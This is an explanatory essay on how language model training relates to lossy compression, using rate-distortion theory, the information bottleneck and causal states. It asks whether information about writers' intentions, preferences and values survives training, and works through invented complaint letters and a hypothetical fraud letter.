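# What Language Model Training Keeps and Discards About Human Goals

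## What does it mean to say that a language model compresses text?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a document and assigns a probability to each short piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly adding one such piece. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing, called the corpus. The weights take up far less space than the corpus, so many researchers describe training as lossy compression, which keeps some of the original and permanently discards the rest, as JPEG does with a photo.

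Three kinds of information matter a lot to anyone who wants AI systems to act on people's behalf: what a writer or user is trying to do, what people prefer and value, and the signs of rare situations in which a mistake would be dangerous. People who write about language models use "compress" and "keep" in several senses each, so it helps to define both words before looking at evidence about which information survives training.

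### Tokens, bits and the loss

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes real text and gives a probability to every possible next token. It then receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

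To see where that formula comes from, suppose a letter contains the words "I would like a", and only four tokens ever follow those words in letters of this sort. Someone has to send the next token down a wire as 0s and 1s.

| Next token | Probability | Code | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| replacement | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| repair | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| visit | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

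No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where each one ends. Each extra bit halves a code word's share of the possible messages, so a code word of L bits has a share of 2⁻ᴸ. The average length is lowest when each token's share equals its probability p, which makes its code word log₂(1/p) bits long. For four tokens with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the average is ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits per token. This average is the entropy, H, and no code can have a lower average.

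A model with the wrong probabilities needs more bits on average. If it gives all four tokens a probability of 1/4, it needs 2 bits for every token, a quarter of a bit more than the average with the correct probabilities. Pretraining lowers the next-token loss, which is the average number of bits per token when real text is encoded using the model's own probabilities.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in encoding another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X for someone who knows Y. Suppose half the letter writers want money and always write "refund". The other half want a working machine, and write "replacement" half the time and "repair" or "visit" a quarter of the time each. The overall word frequencies are the same as before. A predictor given the writer's goal needs no bits for the first group and 1.5 bits for the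 second, an average of 0.75, compared with 1.75 without the goal. The mutual information between the goal and the next token is therefore 1 bit. These numbers are invented, and real text is much less tidy.

Shannon (1948) founded the theory behind these measures in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He wrote at the outset that the semantic aspects of a message "are irrelevant to the engineering problem", so a bit about a refund counts the same as a bit about a comma.

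### Lossless use, lossy training

A language model that predicts text well can also compress it well, through arithmetic coding. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per possible token, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the piece for the actual token, divides that piece using the model's probabilities for the next token, and repeats this to the end of the text. The final interval's width is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities, and specifying a number inside it takes about log₂(1/width) bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) accordingly gives the code length as the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, which is the next-token loss summed over the text. A receiver running the same model can reproduce the intervals and recover the text exactly.

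*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. Chinchilla compressed the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a common compression program. It also compressed image patches more than PNG did and recorded speech more than FLAC did, although it was trained mainly on text. But the receiver needs the model's weights to decompress the text, and including them brings the total to 14,008% of the original size, or about 140 gigabytes to send one.

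The sender can avoid this problem by not sending the weights. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained model. The sender encodes each batch of text with the current model, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on that batch. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adopts this view, in which the whole training run is a lossless compressor and the area under the loss curve is the length of the code. That code is separate from the trained model, and in practice developers keep the final weights and never write the code down.

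The claim that matters here is that training compresses the corpus into the weights and loses information in the process. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates this claim from the work on lossless compressors. Arithmetic shows that the loss is unavoidable. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Thirty-two gigabytes is 256 billion bits, or 0.017 bits per token. Chinchilla needed between two and three bits per token on Wikipedia, assuming four bytes per token. Web text is repetitive, but not enough to account for the difference.

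Models seem to store less information than their weights could hold. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can be compressed only by memorising them. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the numerical precision of the weights barely raised this limit. On real text, models memorised samples until they reached the limit, then began to learn general patterns instead as the data outgrew it.

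Whether 3.6 is close to a constant is in dispute. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned too little. They trained one-layer transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on random facts and found that the width needed to memorise N facts grew only with the logarithm of N. However, their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, and the table of token vectors, which they count separately, grew along with the facts. A higher capacity would reduce the loss but not remove it, since the figure of 0.017 bits per token is already based on the assumption that every bit on the disk is useful.

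### The text in front of the model

Training compresses the corpus into the model's weights, but the model can also lose information each time it runs. As a useful simplification, Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, places information from training in the weights and information from the current input in the activations, which are the numbers the model computes layer by layer as it processes the text. The vector of activations at a given layer and position is called a representation. A model's weights could hold a lot of information about refunds while its activations carry forward nothing about which product a particular customer bought.

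In principle, a model's activations lose no information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different representations at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with identical representations. Their algorithm also reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. They conclude that missing information is not the reason when attempts to read something from a model's activations fail.

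That is true but may not help much, because the guaranteed difference could be tiny. Badger took the single final vector that a small model computes for a 512-token passage and trained a second network to reconstruct the passage from it. With a next-token transformer, the reconstruction got 5.0% of tokens right, hardly better than the 4.7% for an untrained one. With a transformer trained to reproduce its own input, it got 33.5%. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so the objective gives the model little reason to store the rest in that vector. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a difference but not its size, and the exact reconstructions used the representations at every position. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions, but the separation between the hardest-to-distinguish prompts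 could shrink substantially with longer contexts and with weights at very low precision. (Nikolaou and colleagues, who measured raw distances, saw no shrinkage at low precision.) For the text a model is currently processing, then, how easily information can be recovered matters more than whether it is present.

### What a complaint letter contains

"What people want" also covers several things. Take a woman who writes to a shop about a washing machine that has broken down twice.

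An intention is what a writer or user is trying to achieve with a particular text. She intends to get a replacement by Friday. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes or responses, whether or not the person states it. She would rather have her money back than a new machine, but she doesn't ask because she believes the shop never gives refunds after thirty days. A value is a standard that a person applies across many situations, both to their own conduct and to other people's. She thinks people should keep their word, so she was angry when the machine broke down a second time after the repairman had promised it wouldn't. She also thinks people should tell the truth, so she doesn't falsely claim that the machine flooded her kitchen, though that might well speed things up.

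Her intention, preference and value leave very different traces in the letter. The letter nearly states her intention. It never mentions that she would prefer a refund, and a reader who assumed that she asks for what she likes best would be wrong about her preference. Her value shows partly in a sentence she left out. "Human goals" is a convenient term for all three, as long as nobody treats evidence about one as evidence about the others.

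Researchers tend to measure something narrower, such as information about how raters rank replies. Conklin and colleagues take pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that raters preferred and one they rejected, and estimate the mutual information between the "preferred" or "rejected" label and a model's representations. This estimate doesn't measure how the letter writer herself ranks refunds and repairs, and it is even further from measuring her views on honesty.

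### Four ways to keep something

Someone who says that a model "keeps" the purpose of a letter like hers might mean any of four things, and each can be true without the next. The weights might hold the general knowledge that people who write such letters usually want a remedy (stored). The model might work out this customer's aim while processing her letter (computed). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's representations, might be able to identify the aim (readable). Or the aim might change the reply (used).

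Facts are the clearest case of storage without computation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently framed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall when answering directly. Calderon and colleagues looked only at outputs, so some of those facts may have been active inside the model without reaching the output. Still, the recovery is what we would expect if the weights held the facts and the first attempt did not retrieve them.

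The classic example of information that a network computes but a linear probe can't read comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which describes a network that learned to predict moves in Othello. Linear probes did poorly at reading the state of the board from its activations, and a two-layer probe did much better. On a network with random weights, the two-layer probe had almost no advantage, so the information about the board was in the trained network and not just in the probe. A linear probe later turned out to work on such networks too, provided the labels marked squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A feature that seems unreadable may therefore just need different labels. Still, nonlinear probes continue to outperform linear ones in other networks. In a small maze-solving network that *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines, they did so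 by up to 17.4 percentage points, mostly on whether the start connects to the goal.

A probe can also find the right answer, encoded in a simple form inside the model, when the model's output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model picked the wrong candidate answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 74% of those trials, 37 times the rate of chance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) documents the same kind of gap for questions about cause and effect. It requires the probe's answer to flip when the causal direction in the question flips, which rules out a probe that only tracks the wording. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes that decoding information from a model is not enough, alone, to show that the model uses it.

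The four also don't strictly build on one another. A model can copy a customer's order number from the letter into the reply without the number ever having been in the weights.

There is reason to doubt that a language model even stores information about human goals. The engineers behind MP3 studied human hearing and dropped what listeners would not miss, but nobody specified what a language model should discard. A table in Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* lists what MP3, JPEG and language models each discard, and the entry for language models is a question mark. The pretraining objective, which shapes the base model, has a term for every token but none for what the writer wanted. Post-training, the later stage that uses instructions, human preferences or rewards, adds people's judgements, but it starts from whatever pretraining left behind. Information about an intention, a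 preference or a value survives pretraining if it helps predict text or comes along with something else that does, but nothing in the objective preserves it otherwise.

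## What does rate-distortion theory say a compressor drops?

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. For a given source of data and a rule for scoring errors, it specifies the smallest number of bits that keeps the average error below a chosen level. It also describes what an ideal compressor drops when it has too few bits to keep everything, which depends heavily on the rule for scoring errors.

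### The rate-distortion function

A lossy code replaces some data X with an approximation X̂. A distortion measure d(x, x̂) puts a cost on each replacement, such as the squared difference between two numbers, or 0 for a correct symbol and 1 for a wrong one. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the least mutual information between the data and the approximation that keeps the average cost at or below D:

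R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂|x) with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here p(x̂|x) is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the approximation, and E is the average. For a source that produces independent symbols from one fixed distribution, Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, prove that R(D) is also the lowest number of bits per symbol that codes can approach. For example, fair coin flips take 1 bit each to reproduce exactly, but only half a bit each if 11% of them may be wrong.

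What a compressor drops depends heavily on the distortion measure. Cover and Thomas give the example of a speech recording shifted slightly in time. The squared error between the original and the shifted version is large, although the two would sound very similar to a listener. D limits only the average distortion, so a code can meet it and still fail badly on a few rare inputs.

The simplest case with a formula is a number that follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², scored by squared error. With no bits, the receiver can only guess the mean, so the average squared error equals the variance. For any smaller error D, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter.

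### Where the bits go

Suppose someone scores complaint letters on how much detail they give about the fault, how angry they are, and how strongly they hint that the writer would rather have a refund. The three scores are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 4, 1 and 0.1, so letters differ a lot in detail and hardly at all in the hint. These numbers are invented, like those for the refund letters earlier. A compressor has to send all three scores in a few bits with the smallest possible total squared error.

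Each bit cuts a score's error to a quarter, so the next fraction of a bit reduces total error most when it goes to the score with the largest remaining error. The detail score starts with the largest error, 4, and gets every bit until its error falls to 1. Detail and anger then share the bits equally, and their errors fall together. The hint gets nothing until both errors reach 0.1. This method is called reverse water-filling. The error shared by the scores that receive bits is the water level θ, and a score with variance v gets max(0, ½ log₂(v/θ)) bits.

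| Score | Variance | Bits at θ = 0.25 | Error left | Bits at θ = 0.05 | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.16 | 0.05 |
| Anger | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| Hint | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 5.1 | 3 | 0.6 | 5.82 | 0.15 |

At a water level of 0.25, the code uses 3 bits and preserves about 88% of the total variance but nothing about the hint, so the receiver reconstructs the same average hint for every letter. This loss can't be detected from the 88% figure alone. At a level of 0.05, the hint gets half a bit and the total rises to about 5.8 bits. The best code keeps nothing about the hint until the budget reaches about 4.3 bits.

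### A goal the compressor never sees

The compressor in that example had direct access to everything it was supposed to preserve. When a person writes with a goal, the compressor receives only the text, and we have to infer the goal from it. Indirect rate-distortion theory covers this case. Dobrushin and Tsybakov studied it in 1962 for signals that reach the encoder already mixed with noise. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Characterizing Semantic Information* (Liu, Zhang and Poor, 2021) uses the theory to model meaning. It pairs an observation X, such as an image, with a hidden state S, such as its correct label. For a complaint letter, X would be the text and S the writer's goal.

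An encoder without access to S can't work out the actual cost of a wrong guess about it. But it can work out the expected cost given the text:

d̂(x, ŝ) = E[d(S, ŝ) | X = x]

If a letter leaves a 70% chance that the writer wants a refund and a 30% chance that she wants a replacement, guessing "refund" has an expected error of 0.3 and guessing "replacement" 0.7. For any encoder that works only from the text, this expected error equals the actual error on average. The problem of preserving information about a hidden goal therefore becomes an ordinary text compression problem, except that distortion is measured by the expected error about the goal.

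Often the receiver needs the observation as well as the hidden state. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources*, give the example of speech, where the words are the hidden state and the sound wave is the observation. People usually want both, since the sound also carries stress and emotion. The theory therefore sets two limits, Dₛ on the error in the state and Dₒ on the error in the observation:

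R(Dₛ, Dₒ) = min I(X; Ŝ, X̂), with E[d̂(X, Ŝ)] ≤ Dₛ and E[dₒ(X, X̂)] ≤ Dₒ

With squared error, the error in the hidden state splits into two parts:

E‖S − Ŝ‖² = E‖S − E[S|X]‖² + E‖E[S|X] − Ŝ‖²

The first term is the error that an ideal reader with the whole text would still make, and no compressor can reduce it. The second term, the coding part, is the gap between the ideal reader's estimate and the estimate that someone can make from the compressed version.

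Some error is also unavoidable when the state has only two possible values. In one of the 2021 paper's examples, the observation is +1 or −1, depending on the state, plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Even an ideal reader gets the state wrong 16% of the time. If the designer accepts a higher error rate than that, the best code takes into account how strongly the observation favours one answer. Choosing the likelier answer first and then compressing only that answer wastes bits, unless the designer demands the ideal reader's full accuracy.

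In the three-score example, the size of the coding part depends on which score reflects the hidden state. Suppose the state has a variance of 1 and an ideal reader of the exact scores could account for 80% of it, so the unavoidable part is 0.2. If the state is how much the writer intends to get a repair, it might show only in the detail score, because people who want a repair describe the fault at length. The 3-bit code loses one sixteenth of the variance in that score, so the coding part is 0.8/16 = 0.05 and the total error is 0.25. If the state is how much the writer would prefer a refund, it might show only in the hint. The code drops the hint, so the coding part is 0.8 and the total error is 1, which is no better than guessing without seeing the letter.

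The code is the same in both cases, and no other 3-bit code reproduces the scores more accurately. A component's variance measures how much it makes letters differ, regardless of how much the matter means to the person writing.

### When the goal counts

Suppose the designer of the code adds a limit on the error in the preference, so that the error in the hint has to fall by half, to 0.05. If detail and anger stay as accurate as before, this takes an extra half a bit, for a total of 3.5 bits. Without such a limit, the hint reaches that accuracy only when the water level drops to 0.05 for every score, which takes 5.8 bits. Preserving a faint signal therefore takes far fewer extra bits when the designer knows which signal to preserve than when the designer has to preserve everything equally well.

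The designer could also stay at 3 bits and take the half bit for the hint from the other two scores. This code would preserve 85% of the total variance instead of 88%, so it would reproduce the letters' scores almost as well, and it would keep half of the variance in the hint instead of none. Liu and Shao's group found the same pattern in a larger example, with an observation of 64 numbers and a hidden state made of 16 noisy combinations of a few of them. Codes that reproduced the observation about equally well could differ considerably in how well they reproduced the hidden state. Their explanation is that many ways of describing a long list of numbers give a similar total error, but few of them suit a particular feature of the list. In a simpler class of Gaussian cases, they also show that the best code gives each component its own water level, which is lower for components that matter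 more to the hidden state.

(Engineers who work on "goal-oriented communication" use much of the same theory. In that field, which Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) survey in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, the goal is the task that the machines exchanging messages are trying to complete. Here the goal is the thing to be inferred.)

A compressor that ignores the hidden state can sometimes do as well as one designed to preserve it. Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2016), in *Compress-and-Estimate and the Shannon Risk*, studied codes that are optimal for the data but ignore the signal behind it. In one of their cases, several noisy measurements all reflect a single Gaussian signal. The signal makes the measurements rise and fall together, so their shared direction has the largest variance and gets the first bits. Up to a rate of ½ log₂(1 + γ), where γ is the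 combined signal-to-noise ratio, such a code matches the best code designed for the signal. With γ = 15, that covers the first 2 bits. Beyond that point, it spreads further bits over all m measurements, and the coding part of the error falls roughly m times more slowly than it would with the best code.

Another of their cases concerns estimating an unknown average from a long series of measurements. If a good code compresses each measurement to 1 bit but wasn't designed with the average in mind, reaching a given accuracy takes at most two thirds more measurements. A code designed for the average would need no extra measurements in the long run. This fairly small penalty suggests that patterns repeated across a very large number of texts can survive compression that isn't designed to keep them. That would apply to what customers usually want after a second breakdown, but not to one customer's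 unstated wish that shows in half a sentence of one letter.

In the opposite case, a component with little variance is decisive. *Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks* (Miguet, Dupraz and Mary, 2026) models a hidden category behind a set of Gaussian measurements. When the encoder minimises squared error, it drops the components with the smallest variance first. But a component separates the categories well if their averages are far apart relative to the spread within each category, which is possible even when its total variance is small. Suppose that the hint score averages +0.3 among customers who would prefer a refund and −0.3 among the others, in equal numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. Its total variance is still 0.1. The exact score would identify the preference correctly more than 99.8% of the time, and one bit would be enough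 to transmit the answer. If an encoder of this kind drops the hint and the other scores carry no information about the preference, the receiver can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right.

### Keeping what a set of tasks requires

A designer who wants to preserve goals has to name them, and usually can't list every question the data might later be used to answer. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) offers an alternative. The designer specifies which differences between inputs will never matter, and the code has to serve every task that doesn't depend on those differences. For example, if the order of a series of coin flips will never matter, all series with the same number of heads are equivalent.

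Let M(X) be a label for the group of equivalent inputs that X belongs to. Dubois and colleagues prove that the lowest possible rate is

Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ

where H is the entropy and δ is the largest increase in log loss, in bits, that the designer will accept on any of the tasks. (Log loss is the same penalty that language models receive in pretraining.) Recording 1,000 coin flips exactly takes 1,000 bits. Recording only the number of heads takes about 6 bits on average, and it answers every question that doesn't depend on order just as well.

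The savings on real images were large. Dubois and colleagues took CLIP, an existing network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match each image with its text, and added a component that compresses its output. They then trained a new classifier on the compressed output for each of eight image collections. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, the compressed version needed about 1,350 bits per image, 1,104 times fewer than the 1.49 million needed for JPEG. The new classifier was 76.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for a strong classifier working from the original images. On the other seven collections, the savings ranged from 7 to 150 times.

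The comparison with JPEG favors the experiment's compressor, because JPEG was designed to produce images people can look at. Still, the experiment shows how little of an image a typical classification task needs, and the compressor discards the rest. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, Dubois and colleagues treated progressively more differences between images as irrelevant, while always preserving the identity of the digit. The rate fell from 185 bits per image to 79 and then to 5.7. Naming one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, so at the last setting the code had room for little besides the digit itself, and details such as the slant of a seven were lost.

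Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that better rates require an "irrecoverable loss of information", which becomes a problem if the desired tasks change. For example, a code that keeps roughly what a caption would mention may make it impossible to trace the outlines of objects. Their results may show the same problem. Compressing CLIP's output changed accuracy by 0.3 percentage points or less on six of the eight collections, but accuracy on images of biological tissue fell from 84.5% to 80.9%. Captions on the internet seldom describe tissue samples, so one would expect the worst result there, though a single collection is weak evidence.

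They also checked whether images with different labels ever had the same code, and concluded that the compression had destroyed nothing the eight tasks needed. If so, accuracy on tissue was lower because the information was harder for a classifier to read, though still present. But the check is weak, because with more than 1,000 bits per image, nearly every image could have its own code regardless of what the code preserved.

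The same reasoning applies to letters. Suppose every task on the designer's list depends only on which remedy a letter asks for, and two customers ask for a replacement, one who wants it and one who would prefer a refund. An optimal code merges their letters, and no later analysis of the code can separate them. The second customer's preference is lost because no task on the list depends on it, even if nobody decided that it was unimportant.

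### Where neural networks depart from the theory

These results hold for a known source, an optimal encoder and an explicit limit on the rate. A neural network trained on text does not meet any of these conditions well.

The theorems mostly concern long runs of independent draws from a distribution the designer knows. In text, each word depends on what came before, and a model has to learn the distribution from a finite sample. Liu and Shao's group call the assumption of independent draws idealistic, and the 2021 paper leaves open how to estimate its rate-distortion function from finite data. Working without full knowledge of the source needn't take many extra bits. In research on storing network weights at low precision, *Price of universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit* (2026) proves the small upper bound given in its title. But that result concerns how well a code can do,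 and a model trained on a finite sample also has to learn which faint patterns are real.

An optimal encoder is also unattainable. Training adjusts a fixed architecture step by step, and the resulting code may be much worse than the best one. Miguet and colleagues split the extra bits that a learned encoder needs into two nonnegative parts. The architecture loss comes from restricting the encoder to what a given network can express. The surrogate loss comes from training it on a substitute for the real task, such as reproducing an image when the receiver only wants its category. For human goals, next-token loss is a surrogate in this sense. It may be a much better one than squared error, depending on how much inferring what the writer wants improves prediction.

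The limit on rate is the hardest assumption to apply to language models. When training compresses a corpus into weights, the weights have a finite capacity, though researchers dispute its size. When a model processes a prompt, nobody sets the number of bits it can keep. Akyol (2026) argues in *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* that attention, representation size, context length and available computation act as implicit limits. This interpretation is plausible, but the paper's theorems are about Gaussian signals and a rate fixed in advance, and it is unclear what rate to use for a transformer. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the rate could in principle be as large as the information in the whole prompt.

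The CLIP experiment gives some idea of what happens when the number of bits isn't limited. Before Dubois and colleagues added their compressing component, CLIP's output took about 15,200 bits per image, roughly 11 times as many as afterwards, and most of the extra bits made little difference to accuracy. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which never explicitly required it to discard anything. Reverse water-filling describes what a compressor must drop when bits are scarce, but a network with bits to spare might keep the hint about the refund even though nothing in its training required it.

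## What must be kept in order to predict the rest of a text?

In pretraining, distortion is log loss on the text that comes next. Goals affect what people write, so a representation that discards information about them may predict the rest of a text badly. In theory, an ideal predictor must keep its probabilities over a writer's goals if they change the odds of any later text, but it can discard differences that don't affect those odds.

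### Log loss as distortion

Cut a document in two at some point. Let X be the text before the cut, Y the text after it, and Z a representation computed from X. Suppose someone who sees only Z has to predict Y under log loss. The best probabilities to give are p(y|z), the frequencies of the continuations among all pasts that share the representation. The average cost is then

H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y)

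The entropy of the rest of the text, H(Y), does not depend on the representation, so lowering the log loss on that text is the same as raising the mutual information between the representation and that text.

In indirect rate-distortion theory, the encoder sees one thing and the receiver wants another. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, show that when Y is the thing the receiver wants and log loss is the distortion, this problem becomes the information bottleneck. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, had introduced the bottleneck as the search for a representation that minimises

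I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

I(X;Z) is the number of bits the representation keeps about the past, and I(Z;Y) is the number of bits it saves in encoding the future. Each bit saved justifies keeping up to β bits. Since Z comes from X alone, each bit kept can save at most one bit, so when β is 1 or less, keeping anything brings no net benefit. As β grows, the best representation approaches one that keeps everything about the past that helps with prediction.

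Suppose letters open in one of two equally common ways. After one opening, 90% of writers ask for a refund, and after the other, 10% do. Remembering the opening takes 1 bit and cuts the uncertainty about whether a request will follow by 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47. If the only choice is between remembering and forgetting, remembering is better when β is above 1/0.53, or about 1.9. A noisy memory, which sometimes records the wrong opening, takes less than a bit and can be better than forgetting once β is above about 1.6.

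Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best code:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · 2^(−βD), where D = KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode Y when predicting with p(y|z) instead of the correct p(y|x). Pasts therefore tend to share a representation if similar text follows them, even if their own wording is very different. The designer doesn't have to choose this distortion measure, because it follows from the choice of Y, which is useful when the right measure is hard to write down. In the paper's example of speech, nobody knows exactly which differences between sound waves matter to a listener, but it is easy to specify that the transcript should be preserved.

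### Which features enter first

The bottleneck has an exact solution if the past and the future are jointly Gaussian. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, proved that the best representation starts out empty and takes in features of the past one at a time as β rises. Each feature is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the past. If ρ is its correlation with the matching weighted sum for the future, it enters at

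β = 1/(1 − λ) = 1/ρ²

where λ = 1 − ρ² is the share of the feature's variance that remains uncertain to someone who knows the future.

Keeping R bits about a feature saves −½ log₂(1 − ρ²(1 − 2^(−2R))) bits in predicting the rest of the text. When R is very small, this is close to ρ²R, a saving of ρ² bits for each bit kept. The saving per bit falls as R grows, so keeping any information about the feature is worthwhile only if βρ² is greater than 1, which gives the threshold.

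| Correlation with the future | Threshold β | Bits kept at β = 10 | Bits kept at β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the bottleneck, a feature's variance does not affect how early it enters. Under squared error, the hint that a customer would rather have a refund came last because letters differ so little in it. Under the bottleneck, multiplying all the hint scores by 100 would change nothing. The hint enters first if it is the best guide to how the correspondence continues, and last if it hardly affects later text.

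The same threshold applies outside the Gaussian case, where features can be nonlinear. According to *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020), the representation gains a new feature when the strongest correlation between past and future that it has not yet captured equals 1/√β. The two openings fit this rule. Their correlation with the refund request is 0.8, and 1/0.8² is 1.56, the value of β at which a noisy memory becomes worth keeping.

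Pretraining has no explicit β, so only experiments can show whether trained models come near the bottleneck's bound.

### When two pasts count as the same

Suppose that prediction matters so much that no loss of it is acceptable. The smallest representation then merges two pasts exactly when they imply the same distribution over all futures:

x and x′ are in the same state if and only if P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | X = x′)

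Physicists who study the limits of prediction call these groups causal states. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connected them with the information bottleneck soon after its invention.

Causal states are a sufficient summary of the past: someone who knows only the state can predict the future as well as someone who knows the whole past. They are also the smallest such summary. If a summary groups together two pasts with different futures, it has to make the same prediction for both, which is wrong for at least one. A summary that predicts equally well can therefore differ from the causal states only by splitting them into finer groups, which take at least as many bits to record.

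*Optimal Causal Inference* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) gives the example of a source that produces 0s and 1s at random but always follows a 0 with a 1. Only the last symbol affects the future, so there are two causal states, and recording the state takes 0.92 bits. The last three symbols contain 2.25 bits, so 59% of that information is useless for prediction.

They also proved that the bottleneck recovers exactly the causal states in the limit as the penalty on memory falls towards zero. With no penalty at all, it doesn't single them out, because every summary that predicts perfectly scores equally well, including a complete copy of the past. A language model therefore has to keep some distinctions to predict well, but it doesn't have to forget any.

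A predictor with too little memory for perfect prediction has to treat some pasts as the same even though their futures differ. Still and colleagues studied this with a process called random-random-XOR, or RRXOR, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. They used three past symbols to predict the next two. Perfect prediction took eight states, which kept the entire history of about 3 bits and provided 0.23 bits of information about the future. A four-state model captured half of those 0.23 bits with a third of the memory, and another model captured 90% with 70% of the memory.

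Figures like these depend on how much past and future the calculation covers. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, found that for another simple process, the same three-and-two window captured only 27% of the information the past holds about the future. They avoid the problem by finding the causal states first. They prove that compressing the causal states gives the same result as compressing the whole past, if the distortion depends only on how well the code predicts the full future. They also point out that for many processes, perhaps most, recording the exact causal state would take infinitely many bits, so any real predictor of such a process must use a lossy version.

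### Two letters with the same first paragraph

A writer's goal is a cause of the text that the predictor never observes. At most, the predictor can have a belief state, which is the probability of each possible goal given the text so far. An ideal predictor has to keep these probabilities if they affect its predictions of any later text.

Suppose two people write to an elderly man they have never met. Both begin with the same paragraph, which says that the writer has been looking into their family history and thinks he may be a cousin. One wants to see old photographs, and the other wants to empty his bank account.

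At the end of that paragraph, a model has the same representation of both letters because the text so far is identical. If 1% of letters with this opening are fraudulent, an ideal predictor would assign each letter a 1% probability of fraud, and a probe for fraud could recover only that probability.

The fraudulent letter then mentions that a lawyer is holding an inheritance for the family. Suppose 30% of fraudulent letters with this opening contain such a sentence, but only 0.1% of honest ones do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fraud rises to (0.01 × 0.3)/(0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 75%. The next sentence is a remark about the weather, which honest and fraudulent writers make equally often and in the same words. After that, half of the fraudulent writers ask for an account number, compared with 0.1% of the honest ones.

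| Latest sentence | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| Shared first paragraph | 1% |
| The lawyer and the inheritance | 75% |
| The weather | 75% |
| Request for an account number | 99.9% |

During the weather sentence, the probability the predictor assigns to fraud has no effect on its prediction of the next word. But if it lets that probability fall from 75% back to 1%, its prediction loss on the later request for an account number is 7.4 bits instead of 1.4. Averaged over all letters with this opening, remembering the inheritance sentence reduces the loss by less than a hundredth of a bit, because few letters contain that sentence. For the same reason, remembering it takes only about 0.04 bits of memory on average, so it is worthwhile once β is above about 5.

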